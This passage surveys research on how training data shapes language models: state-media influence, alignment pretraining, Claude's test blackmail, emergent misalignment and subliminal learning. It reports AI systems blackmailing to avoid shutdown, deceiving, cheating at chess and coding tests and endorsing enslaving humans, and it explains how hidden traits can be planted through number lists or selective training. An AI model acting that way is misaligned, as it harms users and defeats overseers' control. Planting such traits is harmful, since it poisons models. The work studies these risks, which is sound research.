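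Bad data do less harm if the model can tell them apart from good data. Li and colleagues also tested two earlier methods that mark each piece of pretraining text with its toxicity, so that a user can later ask for the harmless kind. These reduced toxicity on Toxigen from 41.4 to 22.0 and 19.0, but on Real Toxicity Prompts only from 31.2 to 28.3 and 30.1. Someone has to recognise bad text before marking it, which is hardest when the text is machine-made. *SynthSentry* (2026) notes that the studies documenting collapse offer no way to tell whether an unlabelled corpus is contaminated. *Universality of the π²/6 Pathway in Avoiding Model Collapse* (2024) points out that accumulation doesn't need one, because each model trains on all the data so far, real and synthetic alike. The original human text does have to remain in the corpus.

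## Whether accounts in the corpus become the model's opinions and conduct

Text can influence a model without being wrong or abusive. A corpus also contains polished articles that praise a government and stories in which an AI deceives the people who built it. If models resemble their data, they should repeat the articles' opinions and behave like the AI in the stories. Opinions are the easier case because a model can repeat one without treating the text as a description of itself.

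### State media and political opinions

Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *State media control influences large language models*, examined whether governments influence chatbots through the news they control, with China as the main example. They collected about 531,000 newspaper articles that followed scripts from the central government, and 199,000 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches President Xi Jinping's ideas. They searched for the articles' wording in CulturaX, a public collection of web text with about 189 million Chinese documents. A document counted as a match if it shared enough five-word sequences with an article to suggest copying. They found 3.1 million matches, or 1.64 per cent of the documents, about 41 times the number of documents in CulturaX from Chinese Wikipedia.

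State media have a larger presence in text about politics than that share suggests. Among documents that mention China's leaders or political institutions, 3 to 24 per cent matched, depending on the keyword. For a question about the Communist Party, the share in text about the party matters more than the share in the whole corpus. Only 12 per cent of the matches came from known government or news sites, so a developer who blocked those sites would have missed most of the copied wording.

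Companies don't publish the corpora behind their commercial models, so the team tested for memorised phrases. They chose 1,000 twenty-word phrases typical of state media, gave five models the first ten words of each and counted the endings that nearly matched. The models completed between 3 and almost 10 per cent of the phrases, at least as high a share as for typical phrases from other Chinese web pages. The web phrases were not unseen text, so this is weaker evidence than a matched comparison. But the team estimated that the state-media phrases were harder to predict, so the models are less likely to have guessed them.

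To test how such text affects a model, Waight and colleagues continued next-token training of Llama 2 13B, a Meta model that had seen very little Chinese. They trained each version on up to 64,000 documents of one kind: scripted articles, other state-controlled news on similar topics from the same years, or ordinary Chinese web pages. After fine-tuning each version on the same English instructions, they asked it 144 questions in Chinese about Chinese politics. They used GPT-4o to judge whether each answer was more favourable to the government than the answer from a version trained without the additional Chinese text.

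After only 6,400 scripted articles, the new answer was the more favourable one almost 80 per cent of the time. The other two kinds of text had weaker effects. When asked whether China is an autocracy, the version trained on web pages answered yes, while the version trained on 64,000 scripted articles answered that China is a democracy. This shows that state media can change a model's answers, but the articles came near the end of training, where they have the most influence. The same articles scattered through pretraining might have had a smaller effect.

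To test commercial models, the team asked GPT-3.5 the same questions in Chinese and English, then translated the answers so that the judges could not tell which language each had come from. On average, 75.3 per cent of the nine judges rated the answer to the Chinese prompt as more favourable to China. For questions about other subjects, the figure was 52.8 per cent, about what guessing would give. With a language model as the judge, it was 72.6 per cent for GPT-3.5 and 84.0 per cent for the more capable GPT-4o, so greater ability did not remove the difference. These percentages measure how often one answer was more favourable, not by how much, so a slight but consistent difference in tone could produce a high figure.

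A language model might answer differently in two languages because doing so can lower its loss. If Chinese text about the Chinese government is more favourable than English text, the model predicts both better by making its opinions depend on the language. A recipe model similarly uses context when it predicts tablespoons of salt after careless prose. The language model then has no single opinion of the Chinese government, so someone testing it in English could miss much of the Chinese text's influence.

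The language comparison alone cannot show that state control is the cause, because people may write more favourably about their own country anyway. The team compared 37 countries that are each home to at least 70 per cent of the speakers of their national language. Where the press was less free, answers in the local language tended to favour the government more than answers in English did. This pattern did not appear when the team asked about the United States or China in the same languages, so it does not come from a generally warmer tone in those languages. It is still only a correlation, because countries with little press freedom also differ from others in many other ways. But it is consistent with the training experiment and the copied phrases, and it held when the team repeated the main comparisons on newer models.

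Developers themselves can also have a large effect on a model's opinions. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, gave answers more favourable to China than GPT-4o's for 99 per cent of the prompts, in both English and Chinese.

### Stories about AI from the start of training

An account of AI can affect a model's conduct only if the model applies it to itself. An AI is misaligned if it pursues aims that its developers did not intend. Self-fulfilling misalignment is the idea that a model may become misaligned because its corpus describes misaligned AIs.

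*Alignment Pretraining* reports a controlled test of this idea. The team trained models with 6.9 billion weights on 500 billion tokens of web text, followed by 50 billion tokens of midtraining. The default model was trained on ordinary text. For a filtered model, the team removed documents that discussed AI or portrayed hostile non-human minds, such as the computer HAL 9000, and replaced them with other web pages. The filter removed about 9 per cent of the pretraining documents. Two more models were trained on ordinary text plus about 1 per cent of synthetic documents, which described AIs behaving badly for one model and behaving well for the other.

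The test had 4,174 questions, each offering a choice between an aligned and a misaligned action. In one question, the model is designing its successor and can make the successor loyal to the developers' goals or secretly loyal to the model's own. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote 2,671 of the questions from articles and podcasts about AI risk. For each of these, the team generated about 2,800 documents of each kind in which an AI faced a similar choice. The documents included news articles, research papers and film summaries. The other 1,503 questions came from a textbook and had no matching documents, so they tested whether any effect extended beyond the situations in the documents.

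The table gives the percentage of misaligned choices, and includes models that received the synthetic documents only in midtraining.

| Text about AI in the corpus | Base model: matched questions | Base model: held-out questions | After post-training: matched | After post-training: held-out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 45 | 40 | 35 | 29 |
| Most AI text removed | 31 | 22 | 31 | 25 |
| Bad-AI documents throughout | 51 | 40 | 27 | 19 |
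| Bad-AI documents in midtraining only | 67 | 60 | 45 | 38 |
| Good-AI documents throughout | 9 | 6 | 13 | 10 |
| Good-AI documents in midtraining only | 6 | 4 | 24 | 22 |

Random guessing would select the misaligned action 50 per cent of the time, so the default base model, at 45 per cent, did only slightly better than chance. Adding bad-AI documents throughout training raised the rate to 51 per cent on the matched questions and did not change it on the held-out ones, which is consistent with a model that has no clear preference. The models that received bad-AI documents only in midtraining are better evidence for self-fulfilling misalignment, because they chose the misaligned action well over half the time on both sets of questions.

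Good-AI documents had a much larger effect, which carried over to the held-out questions. But those questions had the same format and covered similar risks, so they were not a very demanding test of generalisation. Removing AI text also reduced misaligned choices, which suggests that ordinary writing about AI has some influence. However, the filter removed a lot of neutral writing about AI as well as hostile writing, so this result does not isolate the effect of stories about evil machines.

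### Why the bad-AI model improved

After post-training, the model with bad-AI documents throughout its training made misaligned choices 27 per cent of the time, compared with 35 per cent for the default model. The team suggests, much as Li and colleagues did for 4chan posts, that post-training can suppress bad conduct more precisely if the model has learned to represent it clearly. The documents may have helped because they also explained why the AI had rejected the aligned action, so the model learned about both options.

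On this account, timing matters because late documents have a stronger direct effect on what the model expects an AI to do. The models that received bad-AI documents only in midtraining made many more misaligned choices at the start of post-training, and still made more than the default model afterwards. But the explanation is untested, and it does not show why the rate of misaligned choices in the model given bad-AI documents throughout had already fallen sharply early in midtraining, when the share of such documents stayed the same. The team cannot explain that fall.

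The default model's score may also be slightly too high. It was the model most likely to favour an answer because of its position in the list. The team asked every question with the options in both orders, so answers based on position come out misaligned half the time. Suppose a model would choose the misaligned action 27 per cent of the time on the merits, but always picks the first option for a fifth of the questions. Its score would be

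0.8 × 27 + 0.2 × 50 = 31.6 per cent

and it would pick the first option 60 per cent of the time overall. A bias of that size would account for a little over half of the gap between the two models. The team also trained each version only once, so chance differences between training runs could have contributed.

The form of the documents also mattered. In another test, the team added fiction about admirable AIs to midtraining, including a version of *Huckleberry Finn* with a steadfast AI companion. These stories worked much less well than the documents based on the test questions. The team notes that many of a novel's tokens are devoted to scenery and plot, and that the other documents may have worked mainly because they resembled the test.

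### The same documents in a larger model

OpenAI tested the same documents on a model about the size of o4-mini, one of its reasoning models. It trained one version on 230,000 good-AI documents (about 340 million tokens), another on the same number of bad-AI documents, and a third on neither. All three then went through fine-tuning and reinforcement learning on mathematics, coding and reasoning. OpenAI left out safety training so that it would not hide the effect of the documents.

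On the questions from *Alignment Pretraining*, the three versions ranked as expected, with the good-AI version best and the bad-AI version worst. The differences were smaller than in the original experiment, and smaller still on the held-out questions. All three versions chose the aligned action much more often than the smaller models had, which left less room for a difference.

The good-AI and bad-AI versions scored about the same on five of seven tests based on chats, including one for deception in conversations drawn from real ChatGPT use. The good-AI version did better in a blackmail scenario, and the bad-AI version did better on a test of concern for people's long-term well-being. The team also tested the models as agents, for example by giving them impossible coding tasks to see whether they would cheat. Averaged over these tests, the three versions did not differ significantly.

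Both versions with additional documents did at least as well on every chat test as the version without them. The one trained on 340 million tokens about badly behaved AIs did substantially better in the blackmail scenario than the version without additional documents. One possible reason is that documents of either kind make alignment a more prominent subject for the model, so it learns good behaviour more readily in later training. Another is that they help it recognise tests, in which case its scores would overstate how well it behaves elsewhere.

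The two experiments differed in several ways:

| | *Alignment Pretraining* | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Model | 6.9 billion weights | About the size of o4-mini |
| Stage | Throughout pretraining and midtraining, or late only | After pretraining |
| Synthetic text | 5.5 billion tokens, or about 500 million if late | 340 million tokens |
| Post-training | Examples and preference pairs, some about safety | Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning on reasoning, without safety training |
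| Tests | Questions with two options, answered with one letter | The same questions, plus chat and agent tests, with reasoning before each answer |

Much of the apparent disagreement comes from differences between the tests. On the questions both teams used, the documents had effects in the same direction. *Alignment Pretraining* used smaller models that were not capable enough for agent tests, so it cannot show whether its effects would have extended to behaviour in those tests.

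The training stage and the amount of text probably explain less. The small models also changed a great deal when the documents came late and made up only 500 million tokens, about 0.1 per cent of all their training text. OpenAI's documents were probably a much smaller share, though. 340 million tokens would be about 0.002 per cent of a corpus the size of the K2 model's. OpenAI suggests that more documents, or earlier ones, might have worked better.

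Post-training may explain why the gap was smaller even on the shared questions. The smaller models had no reinforcement learning, and OpenAI found that additional reinforcement learning changed scores on the chat and agent tests more than the documents did. Practice at reasoning may have taught the models to work out an answer from the details of a situation and rely less on what they had learned about AIs in general. Safety training cannot have corrected the bad-AI model, because there was none. To separate the effect of post-training from that of model size, someone would have to give the same model both kinds of post-training and run all the tests after each.

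### How easily later training overrides the documents

In the experiments by Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic, the benefits of the documents lasted through reinforcement learning. This seems to contradict OpenAI's results, but Anthropic's tasks rewarded harmless behaviour, so the later training encouraged the same behaviour as the documents, while OpenAI's tasks rewarded correct answers in mathematics and code. The documents also differed. Anthropic's described the intended character of one assistant and the reasons for its choices, while OpenAI's described various fictional AIs.

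In other experiments, the effects have proved able to disappear quickly. Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026), in *Alignment midtraining for animals*, trained Llama 3.1 8B on about 3,000 documents that linked AI assistants with concern for animals. The model then scored 77 per cent on a test of reasoning about animal welfare, compared with 40 per cent for a version trained on questions and answers with a similar message. After 5,000 examples of unrelated instruction training, the advantage had gone. The documents supplied about 27 times as many relevant tokens as the questions and answers, which makes the initial comparison uneven but the loss of the advantage more striking.

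*Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when later examples conflict with the documents. The researchers invented a world in which an AI clerk assigns crews to trading voyages. Under its charter, the clerk must share work fairly among qualified crews, but it could instead choose the cheapest. They trained one version of GLM-4.5-Air, an open model with about 110 billion weights, on 190 million tokens about clerks who follow the charter. They trained another version on documents about clerks who maximise profit.

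The team then fine-tuned both versions on 8,192 examples in which the fair choice was also the cheapest, so the examples taught the task without showing which motive lay behind it. When the team later made the two motives conflict, the charter version followed the charter 90 per cent of the time and the profit version chose the cheapest crew 92 per cent of the time. The documents therefore determined how the models generalised from ambiguous examples, as the selection view predicts.

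The team then replaced 164 of the examples, or 2 per cent, with ones that favoured the opposite motive. The rate at which the charter version followed the charter fell from about 90 per cent to 13 per cent, a roughly 60-fold drop in the odds. This fits the swamping view. The profit version changed less, from 92 to 46 per cent, perhaps because models already have some tendency to look for the lowest price.

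In ordinary conversation, the charter version with the conflicting examples still described the charter correctly and endorsed it about as often as the version without them. It kept the opinion it had learned from the documents but no longer acted on it, so someone who tested the model only by asking about its values would not have noticed the change.

Training on documents was also an unreliable substitute for training on examples. Baines and colleagues fine-tuned GLM-4.5-Air on only five of the charter's seven clauses. It followed the other two 53 per cent of the time if it had also trained on the charter documents, and 19 per cent if it had not. The gain was smaller when the documents explained those two clauses but did not show clerks applying them. With another model, the documents' effect fell from 34 percentage points to 8 when the researchers used reinforcement learning without written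 reasoning instead of the ambiguous fine-tuning examples.

These experiments use an artificial task and mostly a single training run for each condition, and the team expects that leading companies have better methods. Still, the 2 per cent result matters for real assistants, because developers sometimes reward bad behaviour by mistake and cannot count on good stories in the corpus to outweigh those rewards.

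### What caused Claude's blackmail

In May 2026, Anthropic gave the best-known example of an account that supposedly became conduct. Gulf News' *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says* reports that the company said the original source of Claude's blackmail in tests was internet text that portrays AI as evil, and that its post-training at the time had made the behaviour neither worse nor better. Leistner (2026), in *Anthropic says ‘evil AI’ stories were responsible for Claude’s blackmail attempts*, describes the cause as fictional stories online.

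The technical account by Kutasov and colleagues is more careful. It considers three hypotheses:

- Safety training had accidentally encouraged the behaviour.
- Other training, such as practice at useful tasks, had led to it as a side effect.
- Safety training had not covered situations of this kind, so the model fell back on what it had learned in pretraining.

They think the last of these is largely responsible, and several results support this view. The model that blackmailed in 65 per cent of tests was a base model with only a small amount of chat training, so the behaviour did not require Claude's full post-training. However, those chats came from Anthropic's own training material and could have passed on some habits of earlier models.

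The team gave several versions of a smaller Claude model reinforcement learning for harmlessness, and all of them improved, including one that had not trained on the special documents. This counts against the idea that safety training had encouraged blackmail. It is weaker evidence about whether practice at useful tasks had encouraged it, because that run used only tasks aimed at harmlessness.

The AI misbehaved more often when it had another name, which also suggests a gap in its safety training. The training had apparently tied good behaviour partly to the character of Claude. But the rate of misconduct was still quite high under Claude's name, so the name explains only part of the problem.

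Better safety data greatly reduced the misconduct. Training on about 10,000 responses in which the model resisted a similar temptation lowered the rate only from 22 to 15 per cent, but it fell to about 3 per cent when the responses also discussed the ethical reasons for resisting. The safety training had evidently left out something the model needed to learn.

None of this shows which part of pretraining the model fell back on. Kutasov and colleagues write that it most likely learned its expectations of AIs from science fiction, but they did not test this by removing the science fiction. A corpus also contains thrillers in which people blackmail each other, news reports of real blackmail and advice on how to negotiate from a weak position. The model might not have needed any story about blackmail. In an example the team quotes, it wrote that being shut down would prevent it from pursuing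 its assigned goal, then chose the most effective way to avoid that. A model could learn this kind of reasoning from any text about people pursuing goals, or from practice at difficult tasks.

The main evidence for science fiction is that stories about admirable AIs reduced the blackmail. Training on 14 million tokens of such stories, which were not about blackmail, significantly lowered misconduct in the tests. But good examples could help whatever the cause was. Suppose the stories had a 90 per cent chance of working if evil-AI text was to blame, and an 80 per cent chance if something else was. Their success multiplies the odds in favour of evil-AI text by

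0.9 ÷ 0.8 = 1.125

which would raise an initial probability of 50 per cent only to 53 per cent.

In *Alignment Pretraining*, good-AI documents reduced misaligned choices on the matched questions from 31 to 4 per cent even in the base model whose corpus had lost most of its AI text. Hostile stories about AI could therefore hardly have caused most of the misconduct that the documents removed. OpenAI's blackmail result also counts against a simple link between such stories and misconduct. Its model blackmailed less after training on bad-AI documents than without them, although it had a different kind of post-training.

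Anthropic's explanation could still be right. There is good evidence of a gap in safety training, and the model could plausibly have learned the behaviour that filled it from stories about hostile machines. To test this, Anthropic would have to remove those stories from the pretraining corpus, replace them with an equal amount of other text, repeat the same post-training and run the blackmail scenario again. A second model, trained with the stories about machines but without stories of human blackmail, would show whether it mattered that the stories were about machines.

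## Traits that cannot be seen by reading the data

When a model blackmails someone, stories in its training data about machines that blackmail their makers are an obvious possible cause. In other experiments, a careful reader of the training data would have predicted the wrong trait or no trait at all. Some of these datasets are visibly bad, but they change the model's behaviour far beyond the subject they cover. Others contain only harmless facts, or only numbers.

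### Insecure code and broad misconduct

In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models on programs with security holes. The Decoder's *Training AI on bad code makes it admire Hitler* reports that they used 6,000 examples, none of which warned the user, to train OpenAI's GPT-4o and the open-weight Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct. The models wrote insecure code, as anyone reading the examples would expect, but they also gave dangerous advice, behaved deceptively and wrote that AI should enslave humans, even when the question had nothing to do with programming. The researchers called this emergent misalignment.

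They also ran two controls, which *Follow the Gradient* (2026) summarises. One group of models trained on secure code, and another trained on insecure code that the user had requested for a harmless educational purpose, such as a computer security class. Neither group became broadly misaligned. The second control matters more because it shows that the effect depends on the assistant giving insecure code to someone who hasn't asked for it, and that the code alone does not cause it.

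*Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) repeated the experiment on GPT-4o and found more misconduct on all six of its tests. The rate rose by 23.1 percentage points on a test of deception, by 19.5 on TruthfulQA, which checks whether a model repeats common falsehoods, and by 13.4 on the study's own test of alignment. Deception may have risen most because handing over flawed code without a warning is itself deceptive.

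Other narrow datasets have stronger effects than code. *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* describes three datasets that produced small models whose answers were misaligned 40 per cent of the time and coherent 99 per cent of the time. For earlier models, the figures were 6 and 69 per cent. The higher coherence matters because nearly a third of the earlier answers made little sense, so some of the apparent hostility could have come from a damaged model. The effect appeared in the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families, even in a model with half a billion weights.

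Fine-tuning a model on bad advice about an everyday subject can make it give misaligned answers on other subjects. *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026) tested Olmo 3 7B with 44 questions and scored its answers from 0 to 9, counting those below 3 as misaligned. More than 95 per cent of the answers were aligned before fine-tuning, but more than 40 per cent were misaligned after the model was fine-tuned on wrong advice about cars, careers or education. The model did worst on questions about safety and harm, which were closest to the bad advice, so part of the increase is ordinary generalisation from similar examples. It also gave misaligned answers, less often, to questions about its view of the world.

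Rates like these depend heavily on the choice of questions, data and model. Other researchers found no emergent misalignment in Qwen3-32B after training it on insecure code. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) compared eight open-weight models on thirteen datasets using a single procedure, and found that two models with the same overall rate could misbehave in quite different ways. Knowing that a dataset causes emergent misalignment is therefore not enough to predict how often or in what ways a given model will misbehave.

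### Bad character or lost restraint

The persona selection model predicts both results, and evidence from inside language models also supports it. Wang and colleagues at OpenAI used a sparse autoencoder, the kind of network Bohacek and colleagues used to list visual concepts, to compare a model's internal activity before and after fine-tuning. They found features associated with a "misaligned persona". The activity of these features predicted emergent misalignment, and changing it made the misalignment stronger or weaker. Owain Evans, one of the researchers who discovered the effect, said in an interview with 80,000 Hours that the model sometimes wrote that it needed to adopt a "bad boy persona".

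A simpler explanation is that fine-tuning removes restraints that earlier training added. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) argues that insecure code erodes a model's earlier alignment, and *Replicating the Emergent Misalignment model suggests it is unfiltered, not unaligned* likewise concludes that the model loses its inhibitions rather than becoming evil. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* found that models that started out better aligned deteriorated more, with a correlation of −0.60. This is only weak evidence of erosion, because a model that already behaves badly has less room to get worse.

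Erosion alone can't easily explain the educational control. If writing insecure code wore away a model's restraints, it should do so whatever reason the user gave for wanting the code. Erosion could still contribute once the examples have suggested a bad character, and it may explain why some fine-tuned models behave more like base models than like malicious characters.

Developers have turned the educational control into a technique called inoculation prompting. If some training examples contain programs that cheat on their tests, the developer adds an instruction to each example telling the model to do whatever makes the tests pass. The model is then less likely to cheat when nobody has asked it to than if it had been trained without the instruction, because the cheating can be attributed to the instruction rather than to the model's own character. Someone who read these thousands of requests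 to cheat would expect the opposite effect. But Dubiński and colleagues found that models can still misbehave when a later prompt resembles the instruction.

### Harmless facts that add up to a person

In a later 2025 study, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned a model on biographical facts that were individually harmless, such as a liking for Wagner's music, but that together matched Adolf Hitler. The model took on Hitler's character and became broadly misaligned.

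A filter that checks each example separately has little chance of catching this. Suppose that each fact is true of one person in four. One fact then says almost nothing about whose life it describes, but 15 independent facts would all be true of only one person in

4¹⁵ ≈ 1.07 billion.

A model that can use distances scattered across its training data to work out that a city identified only by a number is Paris can also work out whose biography it is learning. In the biography case, the examples present the facts as the assistant's own, so working out who the person is changes how the model behaves.

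A person who read all the facts together might recognise Hitler, so this trait is hidden only from someone who reads them one at a time. It is harder to say whether the nineteenth-century outlook that a model in the same study picked up from archaic bird names was hidden. The names came from a book published in 1838, and each was correct at the time. A reader could easily notice that they were old without expecting them to affect answers on other subjects. Betley and colleagues reported a much weaker effect in open-weight models than in GPT-4.1, so a reader who predicted the effect from the names alone would have been wrong about many models.

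### Preferences in lists of numbers

Someone can read a whole dataset carefully and still miss a trait that it passes on to a model. Cloud and colleagues showed this in 2025 with the owl experiment that Qureshi's summary describes, and named the effect subliminal learning. They had a "teacher" model with the trait continue lists of numbers, kept only the answers made up of numbers in the requested format, and fine-tuned a "student" model on them.

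Harmful traits can pass between models in the same way. *Subliminal Learning Across Models* notes that the original study also transferred misalignment through a misaligned model's written reasoning. Press reports focused on the violent results. Hughes (2026), in *'The best solution is to murder him in his sleep'*, stresses that the training data did not mention violence.

The signal seems to lie largely in how often the teacher chooses particular numbers. A model told to love owls might write 087 slightly more often than it otherwise would, for no reason that a person could discover. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) tested this on small Pythia models with 160 million weights. The team replaced every number that the teacher had written with a random draw from the teacher's own distribution of first numbers. This destroyed any pattern in the order of the numbers but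 kept their frequencies. In one case, students named the target 67.1 per cent of the time after training on the original lists, 61.7 per cent after the redrawn lists and 2.5 per cent after control lists. The redrawn lists therefore kept

(61.7 − 2.5) ÷ (67.1 − 2.5) = 92 per cent

of the effect. In the least successful case they kept 40 per cent, so the order or context of the numbers can also matter.

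*Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) reports that Schrodi and colleagues found that the transfer depends on a small set of "divergence tokens", which occur at the rare positions where teachers with different traits would predict different tokens. When they excluded those tokens from the training loss, most of the transfer disappeared. Finding the tokens requires comparing several teachers, so a reader who has only the lists of numbers can't identify them.

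*Beyond Owls* (2026) shows that number lists can also pass on more complicated behaviour. After training on 100,000 lists from a teacher with a tendency to cheat at chess, students attempted to hack the game in 58.3 per cent of episodes. Training also gave these students the teacher's probabilities for the 32 most likely tokens at each position, which are not visible in the lists. With those probabilities, 90,000 lists were enough to transfer a habit of answering in French after a female name. Text alone can also carry a complicated trait, but much less efficiently. The version that used only the written numbers had 4.5 million lists.

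### Why a small step moves the student towards the teacher

Cloud and colleagues also gave a mathematical argument that some transfer is to be expected. Suppose the teacher and student start with identical weights, and the teacher then learns to like owls by taking one small training step, t. A step is a list of changes, one for each weight. Let g be the list showing how strongly each weight affects the model's output on some number prompt. For a small step, the teacher's output on that prompt differs from the student's by

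g · t

where the dot means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the results. Training the student to imitate the teacher reduces the square of this difference. The student's step, s, is therefore

s = η × (g · t) × g

where η is a small positive number that sets the size of the step. The dot product of the two steps shows whether the student has moved in the teacher's direction:

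s · t = η × (g · t)²

A square cannot be negative, so the student can never move away from the teacher. This also holds across many prompts, because each one adds another square. If the teacher's step was in the direction that most quickly increased its preference for owls, any small step partly in that direction also increases that preference.

For example, suppose a model has only two weights, both starting at zero. Its preference for owls equals the first weight, and its output on a number prompt equals the first weight plus twice the second. Training the teacher to prefer owls raises its first weight to 0.1, so its output on the number prompt also rises to 0.1. The student's output is still zero. One training step towards the teacher's output, with learning rate η = 0.1, raises the student's first weight by 0.01 and its second by 0.02. The student's preference for owls is now 0.01, although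 the number prompt had nothing to do with owls.

The result is the same if raising the first weight lowers the output. The teacher's output is then −0.1, and the student can move towards it by raising its own first weight. The two signs cancel because of the square in the formula.

They need not cancel if the student has a different starting point. Suppose a higher first weight raises the teacher's number output but lowers the student's. The teacher's output is again 0.1, but training the student to imitate it now lowers the student's first weight, which weakens its preference for owls. With billions of weights and unrelated starting points, the effects on any particular trait would tend to be small and inconsistent.

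The argument covers only one very small step, whereas fine-tuning takes many. It shows that the student does not move away from the teacher, but not that it moves closer, since g · t can be zero. It also assumes that the teacher's weights have changed, while many experiments only give the teacher an instruction, such as to love owls. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* cites work that helps extend the argument to these experiments. An instruction has nearly the same effect as adding a fixed direction to the model's internal activity, and fine-tuning teaches the student a similar direction.

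*Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) describes the effect as apparently brittle and finds that the strength of transfer varies a lot from one trait to another. It also measures transfer among 30 traits and finds groups of related traits that tend to transfer together. So even a developer who knows which trait the teacher has may find a different one in the student.

The need for a shared starting point more clearly limits the danger. The newsletter Import AI (2025) calls it a very important caveat. For example, someone could not count on changing GPT-4o by publishing number lists from a Llama model. A company that uses one version of its model to write training data for another is at greater risk, because both versions may come from the same base model.

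Ordinary prose can pass on attitudes more widely. *Subliminal Learning Across Models* reports transferring positive feelings about Catholicism, New York City, Stalin and other subjects between model families through normal-looking text. Prose can express an attitude faintly through its meaning, and another model may pick up what a human reader misses. This is therefore not subliminal learning in the strict sense, but someone checking the data faces much the same practical problem.

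### Choosing which random numbers to learn

In a November 2026 experiment, Long and Paulo produced similar effects without a teacher model (*Instilling Behavior by Not Training on Specific Random Numbers*). They took 19,990 prompts that asked for a number list to be continued and filled in the answers with whole numbers that a program had drawn at random from 0 to 999. Since no model had written the answers, they could not contain a message from a model that liked elephants.

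They first trained Llama 3.2 1B Instruct on all the numbers. For each number, they estimated whether learning to predict it would make the model more or less likely to name the elephant as its favourite animal. In one answer, they estimated that 713 and 704 would make this more likely and 64 would make it less likely. Finally, they trained a fresh copy of the original model on the same lists, but calculated the loss without the 27 per cent of numbers estimated to reduce that likelihood most. The model still received those numbers as input but was not trained to predict them, as with the medical words in one of Rathi and Radford's experiments.

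Before any training, the model named the elephant 17 per cent of the time. Afterwards it did so 80 per cent of the time, on average over five training runs. Excluding the numbers that most favoured the elephant had the opposite effect and reduced the rate to about zero, while excluding numbers at random hardly changed it. The method also worked for other animals:

| Animal | Before training | After excluding the numbers that count against it |
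|---|---|---|
| Elephant | 17% | 80% |
| Cat | 2% | 54% |
| Lion | 13% | 47% |
| Wolf | 4% | 45% |

Animals that the model rarely chose, such as the snake and the orangutan, rose only to between 6 and 8 per cent.

The result can be understood as the sum of small accidental pushes, one from each number. Suppose four numbers push the model towards the elephant by 3, 1, −1 and −3 units. Learning all four gives a total of zero, but leaving out the last gives a total of 3. The effect was spread across many numbers rather than concentrated in a few. When Long and Paulo ranked all the numbers and excluded a different tenth each time, the elephant rate rose steadily from 1 per cent without the most favourable tenth to 50 per cent without the least favourable.

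Simple addition probably does not fully explain the effect. When Long and Paulo estimated the pushes using the original model instead of the one already trained on random numbers, excluding the unfavourable numbers raised the elephant rate only to between 25 and 28 per cent. They present the work as preliminary and are unsure why the method works. The method works best on models that treat a multi-digit number as a single token. The best numbers to exclude also vary between models, and even between training runs of the same model design with different random starting points or data orders.

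This is a more extreme case than the owls for anyone trying to predict a model's traits. The pro-elephant and anti-elephant models were trained on exactly the same text, so no inspection of the text could tell them apart. Their training differed only in which tokens counted towards the loss, and even a complete list of those tokens would be little help in predicting the trait without the model itself.

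### A model with no modern stories about AI

A chatbot that talks of enslaving humans after training on a narrow set of bad examples may have learned the role from science fiction. A model whose corpus contains no modern stories about AI can help to test this. Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026), in *Introducing talkie*, describe Talkie, a language model with 13 billion weights pretrained only on text from before 1931, decades before HAL 9000, the Terminator and the first chatbots. Willison (2026), in *Introducing talkie*, gives the size of the corpus as 260 billion tokens of English.

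In October 2026, researchers reproduced both emergent misalignment and subliminal learning in Talkie. The subliminal learning result is unsurprising, because the argument about small steps does not depend on the content of the corpus. The emergent misalignment result is more informative, because it suggests that a model does not need modern stories about AI to generalise from narrow misconduct to a bad character. Text from before 1931 has many swindlers, poisoners and treacherous advisers, and a model could learn from them what sort of person deliberately gives harmful help.

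Experiments with Talkie cannot rule out every influence from stories about artificial beings, because some of these stories predate its 1931 cutoff. Mary Shelley published *Frankenstein* in 1818, and in Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.*, first performed in 1921, robots rise up and kill almost all of humanity. Willison also mentions the risk that later text has entered the corpus, and notes that the chat version's post-training used conversations with Claude and feedback from AI. The chat version may therefore have learned something about how a modern assistant behaves.

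Some evidence suggests that the pretraining corpus itself contains little text from after the cut-off. Levine and colleagues measured how surprising nearly 5,000 short descriptions of historical events were to Talkie. Surprise increased for events after the cut-off, particularly those of the 1950s and 1960s, as expected if the model had not been trained on text about them.

The reproduction is only limited evidence about the cause of Claude's blackmail, because a model trained on thousands of stories about evil machines may still be influenced by them, even if another model can behave the same way without them.

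### Removing examples and replacing them

Developers could avoid laboratory datasets of bad code and random numbers, which are unusual. But the same difficulty appears with the data that companies use to make ordinary assistants. Google DeepMind's research update *SFT drives Gemini's safety properties* reports that most of the safety-relevant traits it examined in Gemini models come from the combination of pretraining and fine-tuning on examples, not from later stages such as reinforcement learning. If so, the obvious way to remove an unwanted trait would be to delete the examples that show it.

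In June 2026, Engels and Nanda explained in Google DeepMind's *Why do naive SFT filters for safety properties fail* why this often works badly. They studied three traits of Gemini 3 Flash after fine-tuning on examples:

- It expressed distress when a user repeatedly told it that it was wrong.
- It doubted that the year was really 2026 when asked to summarise documents from that year.
- It blackmailed people in a contrived test scenario.

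Researchers fine-tuned the base model of Gemini 3 Flash on 10,000 prompts from the training data for Olmo 3, an assistant that did not blackmail or doubt the date. They kept the prompts the same and varied the answers. When the answers came from Gemini 3.1 Pro, the fine-tuned model still blackmailed and doubted the date. Both traits largely disappeared when the researchers used Olmo's original training answers, which models from two other companies had written. Answers from two further models, Kimi K2.5 and GLM 5.1, gave results like those from Olmo's answers.

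Engels and Nanda then looked for the examples responsible. They picked out the 734 prompts for which either model's answer mentioned a date, to test for doubts about the date, and 540 prompts for which either model's answer involved playing a role, to test for blackmail. These sets made up 5 to 7 per cent of the total. In each case, the trait disappeared when they replaced Gemini's answers to those prompts with Olmo's and kept Gemini's answers to the rest. It appeared when they used Gemini's answers to those prompts and Olmo's answers to the rest.

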